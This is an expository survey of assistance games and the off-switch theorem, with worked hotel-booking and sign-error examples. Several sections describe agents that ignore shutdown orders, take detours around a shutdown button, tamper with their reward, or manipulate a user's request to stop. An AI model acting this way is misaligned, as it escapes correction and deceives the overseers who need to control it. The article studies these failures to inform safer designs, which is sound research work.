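# Technical objections to AI agents that are uncertain about their objectives, and how far they explain the approach's neglect by frontier labs

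## Agents that are uncertain about their objective, and why they were expected to accept shutdown

Most artificial agents work towards an objective that somebody fixed in advance, such as a score to maximise or a penalty to minimise. Under an alternative design, called objective uncertainty, the agent's task is to serve a person's objective that its designers do not specify. The agent keeps a probability distribution over what the objective might be and revises it as the person acts, gives instructions or corrects the agent. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, formalised the idea mathematically in two papers in 2016.

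The approach is motivated by the worry that an agent with a fixed objective will resist being shut down. Such an agent will usually achieve more of its objective by staying switched on, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) borrows Russell's short version of the argument, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The same reasoning applies to changing the objective. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that learns its programmers had meant to give it a different goal. Judged by its current goal, letting them install the other one is a loss, so by default it has an incentive to stop them.

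### Decision processes and learning from behaviour

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent that chooses repeatedly. It consists of states, actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less.

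In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see part of the state. It keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possibility for the hidden part, and updates that belief as observations come in. An action can therefore be worth taking for the information it provides, even if it earns no immediate reward. For example, a doctor may order a test that doesn't treat the patient but helps identify the illness.

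Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from recorded behaviour, which is the reverse of planning, where a reward function is used to produce behaviour. IRL requires an assumption about how people turn rewards into actions, usually that they act optimally or nearly so.

The Berkeley design treats the person's reward function as the hidden part of the state. The agent's uncertainty about that function affects its behavior only while it can still receive evidence that could change its choice. According to the off-switch paper, if an agent in an MDP can never learn more about its reward function, it behaves exactly as it would if it were certain of the average of all the candidate reward functions.

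### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a game between a human and a robot that share one reward function. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL; "assistance game" is the later and wider name. Its parts are:

- a set of world states, which both players see;
- two sets of actions, one for the human and one for the robot;
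- a transition rule, which gives the probability of the next state from the present state and both players' actions;
- a set of possible reward parameters θ, and a reward function that depends on the state, on both actions and on θ;
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, known to both players (the common prior);
- a discount factor for later rewards.

The game begins with a draw of θ from the common prior. Only the human sees θ, which stays the same throughout. At each step both players observe the state, choose their actions, see what the other chose and receive the same reward. The robot receives the human's actual reward even when its estimate of θ is badly off.

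The assistance game differs from plain IRL in two ways. First, the robot has the fixed aim of getting the person what she wants. If it sees her drink coffee every morning, it makes coffee for her, whereas a robot that learned her reward function and adopted it as its own would want coffee itself. Second, the person knows that the robot is learning from her, so she has a reason to teach it. Plain IRL treats her as if she acted alone and unobserved.

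A small example in the CIRL paper shows how a person can gain by choosing an action that teaches a robot her preferences. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot begins with a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is really 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Without the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. Russell's slides for a talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), give the totals once the robot has acted. If she makes two staples, the robot infers that she strongly prefers them and makes 90 more, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. Making one of each loses her 0.02 on her own move but raises the total by about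 four. In the optimal solution she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, while a person who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the assistance game reduces to a POMDP with a single decision-maker, whose hidden state is the pair of world state and θ. Planning for two players with different information is usually very hard, but this reduction is possible because θ is the only private information. The robot can therefore play optimally using only the present state and its current belief about θ, without remembering the whole history. The reduced problem can still take a lot of computation to solve. The reduction also assumes that somebody can program both players with a coordinated strategy beforehand, which the researchers concede is infeasible with real people.

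Russell's slides list several behaviours for solutions of the game, including asking questions, asking permission and allowing the off switch. A theorem supports the last of these.

### The off-switch theorem

The off-switch game is an assistance game reduced to one decision. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait, in which case the human either lets it go ahead (U) or switches it off (0). Acting at once represents every way of getting around human oversight, including disabling the switch.

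Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* illustrates this with a hotel booking, an example that Neth (2025) restates with the numbers in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Rob, a software assistant, can book Alice an expensive hotel but does not know how much she would like it. Its belief about the value of the booking is uniform between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth the average, 10, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks first and Alice never errs, she says yes whenever the booking is worth at least zero to her, and no otherwise. She has a 60% chance of saying yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance of saying no, in which case the outcome is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

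Asking Alice first is worth 8 more on average than booking at once, and all of that gain comes from the cases in which she says no. If she would say yes, she gets the same hotel room, with the same value, either way. There is a 40% chance that she would say no, and asking then avoids an average loss to her of 20, so the expected gain is 0.4 × 20 = 8.

The general proof has the same shape. With a human who never errs, waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Write Δ for the amount by which waiting beats the better of the other two options:

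Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E denotes the average under the robot's own belief. Compared with acting at once, waiting removes the negative part of the distribution. Compared with switching off, it adds the positive part. Δ is the smaller of those two amounts, and neither can be below zero. In the hotel case they are 8 and 18. The theorem therefore has two parts: waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative.

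The size of the improvement depends on how much doubt remains. Neth also works through a case in which Rob is 90% sure Alice will like the hotel. The other rows of this table use the same arithmetic.

| Rob's belief about the booking | Book at once | Do nothing | Ask | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, −40 to 60 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| Uniform, −10 to 90 | 40 | 0 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| Uniform, 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
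| Certain that it is worth 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The gain from asking shrinks faster than Rob's doubt. Between the first row and the second, the chance of a refusal falls to a quarter and the gain falls to a sixteenth, because refusals become rarer and each one prevents a smaller loss. With no chance of a refusal that matters, the gain is zero. Rob is then indifferent between asking and booking, and any suspicion that Alice might refuse by mistake makes booking the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove as a corollary that, for a robot that is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a later model in which the human sends a signal and the robot estimates her utilities from it, has the same pattern. The robot never locks out a fully rational human, but with a boundedly rational one, it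 leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

The robot gains information by waiting. If a random device switched Rob off 40% of the time, as often as Alice does, but regardless of whether the hotel suited her, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than booking at once. Alice's refusal is worth having because it depends on U. The off-switch paper compares this to an older result in decision theory, which Neth traces to a 1967 proof by I. J. Good. The result is that, under certain conditions, an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it decides.

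### What the theorem takes for granted

Some of the conditions are in the statement of the theorem, and others are in the setup of the game, where they are easier to miss.

The set-up assumes that the robot's prior is correct, meaning that its initial belief about U matches the distribution from which U is drawn. If the human makes no errors, the argument still holds when the prior is quite wrong. Rob can be far too optimistic about hotels and will still ask, as long as it assigns some probability to Alice disliking this one. If its prior rules that out, it has no incentive to ask. Ryan Carey later constructed counterexamples in richer versions of the game, using faulty priors and reward functions.

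The robot also needs a model of how the human decides in order to treat a "no" as evidence that U is negative, and the theorem assumes that this model is correct. It further assumes that the human is rational, meaning that she knows what the action is worth to her and permits it exactly when that value is not negative. "The Off-Switch Game" calls rationality a strong assumption and then relaxes it.

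The off-switch model has a single round, in which the robot's only information about U comes from the human's answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. If the robot could learn about U in some other way, it might do best to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

The payoffs include no penalty for waiting for feedback, although real questions take time and attention. In the first row of the table, Rob would stop asking if a question reduced the value to Alice by more than 8 units; in the second row, the threshold is half a unit. Neth adds that the question itself might change what Alice wants, a possibility the model excludes.

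Neth also points to two conditions on the agent's own reasoning. It must maximise expected utility, and it must be certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability when it gets the answer. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so he doubts that real systems will meet the second condition.

### Corrigibility is a wider demand

Accepting shutdown is one part of what researchers call corrigibility, and the term often comes up in criticism of the Berkeley work. Soares and colleagues, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, set four minimum requirements for a corrigible agent:

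1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

(The same paper has a second list, of five conditions on a utility function for an agent with a shutdown button. Nayebi (2026) paraphrases that one as the definition of corrigibility, so the number varies from author to author.)

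Of the four requirements, the off-switch theorem covers only part of the first, since it addresses turning the robot off but not altering it. The rules of the game require honesty. A robot that waits must tell the human which action it has in mind and, if she agrees, perform that action. The theorem gives no reason to expect that a robot able to misdescribe its plan would describe it truthfully. The game ends after one choice, so it does not cover broken switches or successor systems.

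Even so, the theorem improved on earlier attempts, because uncertainty about the objective gives the robot a positive reason to leave the switch working, and nobody has to tune a reward for shutdown. Soares and colleagues had tried to build a shutdown incentive by hand, joining an ordinary utility function to a second one that takes over when the button is pressed. They proved that if the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will accept some loss to keep the button from being pressed, and if it is too high, the agent will accept some loss to get it pressed, perhaps by frightening its programmers into it. They examined a remedy that balances the two utility functions so that the agent is indifferent to whether the button is pressed.

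A year before the Berkeley papers, Soares and colleagues considered uncertainty about the utility function and thought it unlikely to lead to a general understanding of corrigibility. Their example, which they admit is simplistic, is an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction and left to discover what produces it. Such an agent would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist being turned off when its programmers objected to the drugging. The agent is uncertain about how to produce satisfaction, but the mistake is in the instruction to treat satisfaction as the goal. The later game excludes this problem by defining the robot's goal as the human's true utility, so every refusal by the human is evidence about that goal.

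### What the proposers claimed

Both papers are fairly restrained in their claims. "The Off-Switch Game" concludes that systems uncertain about their utility function are "a promising area for research", and it leaves repeated decisions and misspecified models to future work. In its simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait but lowered the value, especially when the robot had more actions to choose from. A designer therefore can't make an agent safe simply by maximising its uncertainty without also making it less useful. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" ends with the more ambitious hope of machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along", but this is an aim for the research programme, and the paper does not prove it.

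Russell goes further in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, where he proposes objective uncertainty as a new model for AI development as a whole and expects it to produce behaviour that is "more robust, controllable, and deferential". In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* he says that whether a machine can be turned off is the core of the control problem. He predicts that machines which solve assistance games will defer to humans, leave alone the parts of the world they are unsure about and, in the extreme case, be happy to be switched off. The theorem supports these predictions under the conditions above, but he states them much more broadly in the talk.

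Hadfield-Menell, first author on both papers, claimed much less when Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast on existential risk from AI. He described assistance games as primarily an analytical tool, a way to state the problem of conveying goals to a machine and to study how it can go wrong. He saw practical benefits for near-term systems, such as recommender systems that could pursue richer goals than clicks. But he said that building current technology as the solution to an assistance game would not, on its own, meaningfully reduce existential risk. He thought a system advanced enough to pose such a risk would need to track kinds of uncertainty that the inference methods of the time could not handle, so he recommended investing heavily in research on estimating uncertainty, above all about utilities.

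## What happens when the agent's prior or reward function is wrong

The off-switch theorem holds for a robot that gives some probability to what the human actually wants. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a robot that rules this out because of a programming mistake. Carey, who had funding from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concluded that such a robot may ignore orders to shut down and greatly harm the person it should be serving.

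Carey adapted a model from *Should Robots be Obedient?* by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017). At each step a human gives the robot an order, and the robot decides whether to obey. In the original model the robot knows the human's reward function except for the reward parameter θ. In Carey's version the function itself may contain an error, and the robot does not know this. He also added states in which the human can order a shutdown. The robot assumes that the human gives the best available order at least 99% of the time and a random one otherwise.

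### A sign error in the reward function

The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 90% of cases the robot has the correct reward function. In the other 10%, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

| θ | Safe action | Risky action, true value | Risky action, as the faulty robot values it |
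|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | −50 | 54 |

A correctly built robot follows the human's order because the order reveals θ. A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she orders, since both 2 and 54 are more than 1. Learning θ doesn't help, because if the faulty robot becomes certain that θ is 1, it has an even stronger reason to take the action that will leave her 50 worse off.

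The fault and θ = 1 occur together in 5% of cases, which contributes 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the expected value of the game. The other 95% of cases can't offset this loss, because no outcome is worth more than 2. Even with the best possible orders, the game is worth −1.05 to the human on average, whereas a machine that could only take the safe action would be worth 1.

Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has set out on the risky course but before any harm occurs. The faulty robot believes continuing is worth either 2 or 54, depending on θ, so it carries on. Because it believes a sensible human would want it to continue under both values of θ, it attributes the order to one of her rare mistakes and doesn't change its estimate of θ. The expected loss therefore remains 2.5.

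The faulty robot gives no probability to the action being bad for the human, so the theorem does not guarantee a positive incentive to wait. Carey's explanation is more general. The theorem, like a similar result by Milli and colleagues, assumes that the robot's belief about θ is correct after it has updated on the evidence. With the wrong reward function, that belief is wrong, and further orders do not make it more accurate. Carey notes that a faulty prior would produce the same failures and that a badly chosen discount rate could produce related ones.

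Later papers describe the same dependence. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), the off-switch result applies to an agent that already tries to optimise a human's utility, and building such an agent is an open problem. In *The Veto Variable* (2026), deference depends on the agent's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches the facts.

Carey's games are consistent with the theorem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such errors to future work, but they warned that an agent overconfident about utilities "will be difficult to correct", and the sign error produces an extreme case of that overconfidence. The games do count against treating the theorem as a guarantee about real systems, which programmers build imperfectly.

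### A switch the robot cannot refuse

In the next game, a hard-coded rule makes the robot shut down whenever the human orders it to. The robot knows about the rule and otherwise chooses as before. The human now has a winning strategy that doesn't use her knowledge of θ. She orders the safe action, and if the robot starts the risky action instead, she orders a shutdown. A working robot takes the safe action, worth 1, and a faulty one shuts down, worth 0. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

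This gain disappears if the robot can reach the same goal by a route that avoids the button. The faulty robot takes the detour because it would have to obey a shutdown order, which the human occasionally gives by mistake, and the expected loss of 2.5 returns. The hard-coded rule applies only once the robot receives an order, so the faulty reward function can still lead it to choose a route where no order can reach it.

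A defender of assistance games can reply that any method fails if people build it wrongly. A robot with a single fixed objective and the same sign error would do the same damage, so the games show that objective uncertainty adds no protection against this kind of mistake, not that it makes matters worse. Carey accepts that some part of the system must work for any shutdown button to work. But the button is meant for occasions when everything else has failed, so he thinks it should not depend on the prior, the reward function and the classification of actions all being correct. He would prefer a small shutdown module with code simple enough to verify. The rest of the robot should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. He thinks such a system could quite feasibly be described within the assistance-game framework.

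### Paying the robot to shut down

A designer might try to remove the incentive for the detour by rewarding shutdown. In Carey's game, a large enough reward makes the faulty robot shut down, but it makes the working robot shut down too. Neither then produces anything for the human, so the game is worth 0. Soares and colleagues had predicted that an agent would behave this way if its shutdown reward were too high.

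Under utility indifference, a more careful scheme that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, a robot that shuts down receives the reward it would have expected from continuing. A robot that expects 54 from the risky course gets 54 for stopping, so it loses nothing by obeying.

Carey tests a simple version where the compensating reward equals the reward the robot would expect once it has reached the button. If the detour reduces the robot's reward even slightly, the robot goes via the button, and the human's strategy is again worth 0.9. If the detour increases its reward slightly, the robot takes it and the human loses on average. Carey considers a gain just as realistic as a loss, since the robot might find another use for the button's hardware or computing resources. The detour can also represent the robot removing its own ability to shut down, so this version does not ensure that modified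 or successor systems would obey.

The designer could raise the payment to match the detour as well. The robot would then be indifferent between its best options, so its preferences would often not determine what it does. A rule that breaks ties in the human's favour would make it defer to her wherever shutdown is possible, which would defeat the purpose of giving it any autonomy. Carey leaves the problem unresolved.

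Both repairs drop the shared reward that the off-switch theorem depends on. A bonus for shutting down gives the robot a reason to stop that is unrelated to the human's interests.

### Broader priors and a check on the model

The proposers were studying misspecification themselves by 2017, when three of the off-switch researchers wrote *Should Robots be Obedient?* with Smitha Milli. They define obedience as the probability that the robot follows the human's current order. They prove that a robot with a correct model, acting on its average estimate of θ, never does worse in expectation than one that follows every order. In their simulations, the robot's obedience falls as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the human.

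Errors in the robot's model change its obedience in predictable ways. In this setting, the reward is a sum of an action's features, weighted by θ. A robot whose model lacks a feature the human cares about obeys less than it should, while one whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more.

The robot will disobey any order that no θ in its model can justify. For example, suppose three options score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the two features the robot knows about. No weighting makes the middle option better than both of the others. A person might still order it, perhaps because of a third feature, and the robot would disobey. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot a more complex model if its designers want it to err on the side of obedience.

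A broader prior would help a great deal in Carey's own game. Suppose the faulty robot gave some small probability to the correct sign and expected a mistaken shutdown order one time in a hundred. By Bayes' rule, it would obey the order if that small probability exceeded about 1.1%. Before the order, the robot would value continuing at about 27. Afterwards, it would consider continuing worse than stopping, because the human would order a shutdown on purpose only if continuing meant losing 50.

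This works only if the designers have included the correct sign among the possibilities, and they can't list every mistake in advance. Carey argues that a robot protected this way would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter. Exact reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable, so engineers would have to use approximations that are also free of serious errors. A broad prior therefore reduces the risk from mistakes that someone anticipated, but gives much less assurance about the rest.

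Milli and colleagues also proposed policy mixing, a way for the robot to detect that its model is wrong. As Carey describes it, the robot follows the human's orders for a fixed number of steps and then checks how well its model would have predicted them. If the predictions were accurate, it starts acting on its own estimate of θ. If not, it defers to the human from then on.

In Carey's counterexample, a robot cannot tell two actions apart because its model gives them the same label. The human repeatedly orders the better action, so the robot appears to predict her perfectly and passes the check. It then acts on its own, and whenever it chooses that label it performs the worse action. The losses can grow without limit. If the better action is shutting down, the robot ignores shutdown orders permanently.

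The robot's beliefs about θ may be sound here, but the counterexample breaks the off-switch game's rule that the human and the robot mean the same thing by each action and that the robot stops when the human chooses "stop".

### When an assistance-game agent shuts down as it should

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) returned to the question with a more general model. Everitt was at DeepMind, so this assessment came partly from inside a frontier lab, although the paper records no company decision. In the model, the agent acts once before the human decides whether to request a shutdown and once after. Its first action may influence her request and may also affect whether a shutdown is still possible, for instance if the agent has created other agents that would keep working.

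The paper distinguishes between following shutdown orders and shutting down when it is best for the human. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it always shuts down on request, ensures that the human asks whenever continuing would be worse for her, and keeps things arranged so that shutting down does no net harm. An agent is "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever that is better for the human, given what she knows, whether or not she asks. Carey and Everitt prove that an assistance-game agent is shutdown aligned under four conditions:

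1. By the time it decides, the agent knows the human's values from what it has observed.
2. The agent's decision fully determines whether shutdown happens.
3. The human never requests a shutdown when continuing would be better.
4. The agent knows everything that the human observed before making her request.

The first condition excludes the errors in Carey's earlier games, because a robot with the wrong reward function does not know the human's values. The condition is also surprising for this design, since the off-switch theorem relies on the robot's uncertainty about those values to make it defer, whereas here the robot does the right thing because it already knows them.

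A shutdown-aligned agent can still be disobedient. In the paper's running example, a chatbot can manipulate a user's request to end the conversation. It could distort the request and then do the opposite of what the user says, and it would still be aligned because the conversation would end whenever that was better for the user. A further theorem gives conditions under which an aligned agent obeys the orders that an attentive human would give. One condition is that whenever the human asks for shutdown, or fails to ask when she should, the agent still considers it possible that shutdown is the better option. This is in some tension with a guarantee that requires the agent to know her values already. Carey and Everitt say that the assumptions of both theorems hold only in restricted circumstances.

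They also give an example in which a mistaken prior does harm. A person wants one of three things and reports which. The agent can manipulate her, which may shift her report by one place, and it has a prior over whether the shift occurs. The optimal policy is to manipulate her and then interpret her report according to whichever possibility the agent thinks more likely. This policy is worth more than 2/3 if the agent is right and −2/3 if it is wrong. Leaving her alone and following her report is worth 2/3 either way.

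Utility indifference needs strong assumptions in this model too. It assumes that being indifferent to the shutdown request is enough to make the agent leave the human able to tell when she should ask, and that the agent never loses its ability to comply. In one counterexample, the agent manipulates the human so that she sometimes fails to request a shutdown she wants. The result is worth −1/4 to her, whereas an immediate shutdown would be worth 0.

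Carey and Everitt's own algorithm has the agent maximise its objective subject to three constraints: the agent must be obedient, the human must be able to judge, and shutdown must be harmless. They admit that the last two refer to the human's true utility function, and a designer who had that function could tell the agent to maximise it.

### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to avoid this circularity. He begins with an impossibility result for agents that maximise the expected sum of a single reward. The agent acts in a POMDP with three additions: a shutdown action that yields 0 reward forever, a tampering action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest ordinary reward, and a set of catastrophic states that humans consider bad but the agent's reward function scores as positive.

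The proof covers each addition in turn. The agent won't shut down when it expects to gain by continuing. It will tamper with its reward whenever it can, because tampering yields more reward than any honest action. If a valuable resource lies beyond the catastrophic states, the agent will pass through them to reach it. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can make an agent corrigible in every environment of this kind.

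The theorem assumes that the reward function is wrong about catastrophes. An assistance-game agent with a correct reward function would score catastrophes as bad, and it would tamper only if tampering really gave the human such a large and lasting benefit. So the theorem counts against the Berkeley design in the same circumstances as Carey's sign error.

Nayebi's remedy is to give the agent five separate objectives in order of priority:

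1. **Deference.** The agent scores +1 for proposing an action and waiting, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. **Access to the switch.** It loses score for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** It scores +1 if everything it tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact.** It loses score for moves that change how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
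5. **The task.** It scores for ordinary usefulness, within fixed limits.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights far enough apart that usefulness can never compensate for acting without approval or lying. Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game, an agent following any optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and otherwise pursues the task. It waits because waiting itself earns reward, so it does not need to be uncertain about its objective, and it would wait in Carey's game even with the sign error in its task reward. The drawback is that it asks for approval every time, even for trivial actions.

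*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) stays closer to the Berkeley design. (With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of a lower good can make up for the loss of a higher one.) The paper treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game in which each act includes a separate shutdown instruction. Like an emergency stop, this instruction has a value that does not depend on the task.

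Nayebi's ranking moves the problem of misspecification to the objectives at the top. He allows for an agent that has learned the five scores imperfectly. In his abstract he describes the error as a small mean-squared error, which is a kind of average, but his theorems require the error to be small in every possible history. A sign error in the deference score would change the total by twice that score's weight, and the bound on the probability of failure would then exceed 1 and guarantee nothing. Still, a rule that rewards waiting is much easier to write down and check than a description of human values, so his approach comes closer to the small verified module that Carey wanted.

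The impossibility proof relies heavily on the tampering action, but the one-round game Nayebi uses to prove his remedy doesn't include that action. A weighted sum is also a single reward, so an agent that could replace the whole sum with a larger constant in a long-running game, and gave enough weight to the future, would have the same reason to tamper.

Extending the result to many rounds requires a further assumption about how much the agent cares about later rewards. The penalty for acting without approval in one round has to outweigh anything the agent might gain afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the proof allows later rewards to differ by up to 18 times the largest single-round reward, while waiting can gain the agent at most twice that reward. Nayebi acknowledges that once the discount factor reaches 1/2, putting more weight on deference cannot close this gap, and he proposes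 clipping the rewards. Clipping every round equally would reduce the gain from waiting along with the later rewards, so the clip would have to restrict later rewards more.

Finally, the agent's deference benefits the human only if she uses it well. Nayebi proves this with an overseer who approves every action. The agent waits, tells her the truth and then carries out an action worth −2 to her, even though switching it off would have been worth −1. To guarantee that she benefits overall, he has to assume that she refuses whenever the action looks worse than shutdown and that shutting down is not harmful on average.

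## What happens when the agent's model of the human is wrong

An assistance-game agent can start with a sound prior and the right reward function and still misjudge what a person wants. When Alice turns down a hotel, the agent has to infer her preferences from her answer. To do this, it needs a human model, which gives the probability of each answer under each possible value of the reward parameter θ. The agent uses Bayes' rule to combine those probabilities with its prior, so the same answer leads to a different conclusion under a different human model.

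### How an answer becomes evidence

The standard human model is Boltzmann rationality, or noisy rationality. A Boltzmann-rational person usually picks the better option but sometimes errs, and she makes cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. For the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the probability that she lets the robot go ahead as

P(yes | U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where U is the value of the action to her and β measures how error-prone she is. As β approaches 0 she stops making mistakes, and when β is very large she might as well toss a coin. (Many papers define β the other way up, so that a high value means a more rational person.) With more than two options, the probability of choosing each one is proportional to e^(value/β).

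If β = 10, Alice accepts a booking worth 20 to her 88% of the time, but one worth 2 only 55% of the time. Suppose Rob, the software assistant, thinks a booking is equally likely to be worth 20 or −20 to her, and she refuses it. Rob becomes 88% sure that the booking is worth −20 if it assumes β = 10, but only 62% sure if it assumes β = 40.

A designer can't avoid this by assuming that people never err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the passenger a big red off switch. They work out the robot's incentive to wait, Δ, when its belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

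Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which her probability of saying yes rises with U, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the utility that her interventions would lose if they were random, and the first is the utility they gain because they depend on U. The robot will wait if it is unsure of U and her answers depend strongly on U. If it is confident of U and her answers are erratic, Δ is negative, and the robot goes ahead without asking when it expects the action to be good.

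### How little error it takes

A cruder error model makes the threshold easy to calculate. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability p, whatever is at stake. In the original hotel example, Rob's belief is uniform between −40 and 60, and asking a faultless Alice is worth 18. If she errs, she refuses the bookings she would have liked and accepts the ones she would have disliked, which is worth 0.4 × −20 = −8. Asking is therefore worth

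18(1 − p) − 8p = 18 − 26p

Booking at once is worth 10, so Rob consults Alice unless p, the probability that she is wrong, exceeds 8/26, or about 31%.

That tolerance disappears quickly as Rob grows more confident.

| Rob's belief about the booking | Chance that Alice would dislike it | Value of booking at once | Value of asking | Rob stops asking when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, −40 to 60 | 40% | 10 | 18 − 26p | 31% |
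| Uniform, −10 to 90 | 10% | 40 | 40.5 − 41p | 1.2% |
| Uniform, −1 to 99 | 1% | 49 | 49.005 − 49.01p | 0.01% |

In the middle row, a correct refusal saves Alice 5 on average, while a mistaken one loses her a booking worth 45, and correct refusals are rare. A confident agent will therefore override a person even if it believes people seldom make mistakes. In the last row, a believed rate of about one mistake in 10,000 is enough.

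Whether Rob asks Alice depends on the form of the error model as well as the overall error rate. In the middle row, if Rob assumes Boltzmann errors, it keeps asking as long as it expects her to be wrong less than about 8% of the time. The limit is that high because most of those errors concern bookings that hardly matter to her. If Rob assumed a flat error rate instead, the limit would fall to 1.2%.

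Rob acts on its estimate of Alice's error rate, which may be wrong. Suppose Alice never errs and the booking's value is uniform between −40 and 60, but Rob believes that the range is −10 to 90 and that she errs 2% of the time. Rob books at once, which is worth 10 to her on average, whereas asking would have been worth 18. Rob would still have asked if it had made only one of these mistakes. The off-switch theorem holds even when the robot's prior is badly wrong, provided the robot trusts the human completely, but a little unwarranted distrust removes that protection.

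*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the agent's choice to two probabilities: that the human prefers the action, and that she is behaving rationally. The agent has to trust either its own belief or her judgement, and it can be wrong about both her preference and her rationality.

### More rounds, longer plans and the price of a question

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes three assumptions of the off-switch game, one at a time: that it lasts one round, as the hotel game does, that the human is rational, and that asking for her feedback has no downside. In the paper's version, the robot can propose whole plans as well as single actions, and it can do nothing for a round without switching off.

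Their first game lasts 100 rounds. The robot has two actions, *a*, which is worth −1 each time, and *b*, which is worth 1, but it knows neither value. It proposes *a*, and the human tells it to switch off. The robot correctly infers that *a* is not worth doing. In a one-round game it would now switch off. But 99 rounds remain in which *b* might prove useful, and the robot can't find out whether it is if it switches off. The optimal policy is therefore to ignore the order, do nothing for the rest of the round and propose *b* in the next.

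The human could give only two answers, so she had to say "off" even when she only wanted to reject the robot's current proposal. Freedman and Gleave fix this by adding a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ordering a shutdown. A rational human will then say "off" only if the robot has nothing better to offer, so the robot has no reason to stay on when she says it. But this fix depends heavily on her being rational. Skipping a round carries no penalty in this game, so if the robot assigns even a small probability to her having said "off" when she should have said "wait", it does better by staying on and asking again.

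That suspicion becomes more reasonable as plans get longer, because people find it hard to judge a plan that branches over many rounds. Freedman and Gleave imagine a human who approves good plans 90% of the time and mistakenly orders a shutdown the other 10%. In the middle row of the hotel table, Rob would stop consulting someone that unreliable. Freedman and Gleave suggest that the human approve only plans in which the robot asks about every small step, since she can judge those accurately.

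This makes the burden of giving feedback harder to ignore, because the number of questions now grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that would be safe but nearly useless because it asks whether to shut off before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. Once each question carries a penalty, the optimal robot skips some of them and acts on its own judgement.

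A commenter on the post doubted that small steps are safe to approve, because somebody asked to approve individual bits sent over an internet connection would have no idea what the bits would do. One of the post's two authors replied, agreeing that the right step size is an unsolved problem. The original CIRL paper treats "make paperclips" as one action, but the action could as easily have been "build a paperclip factory" or "bend this wire".

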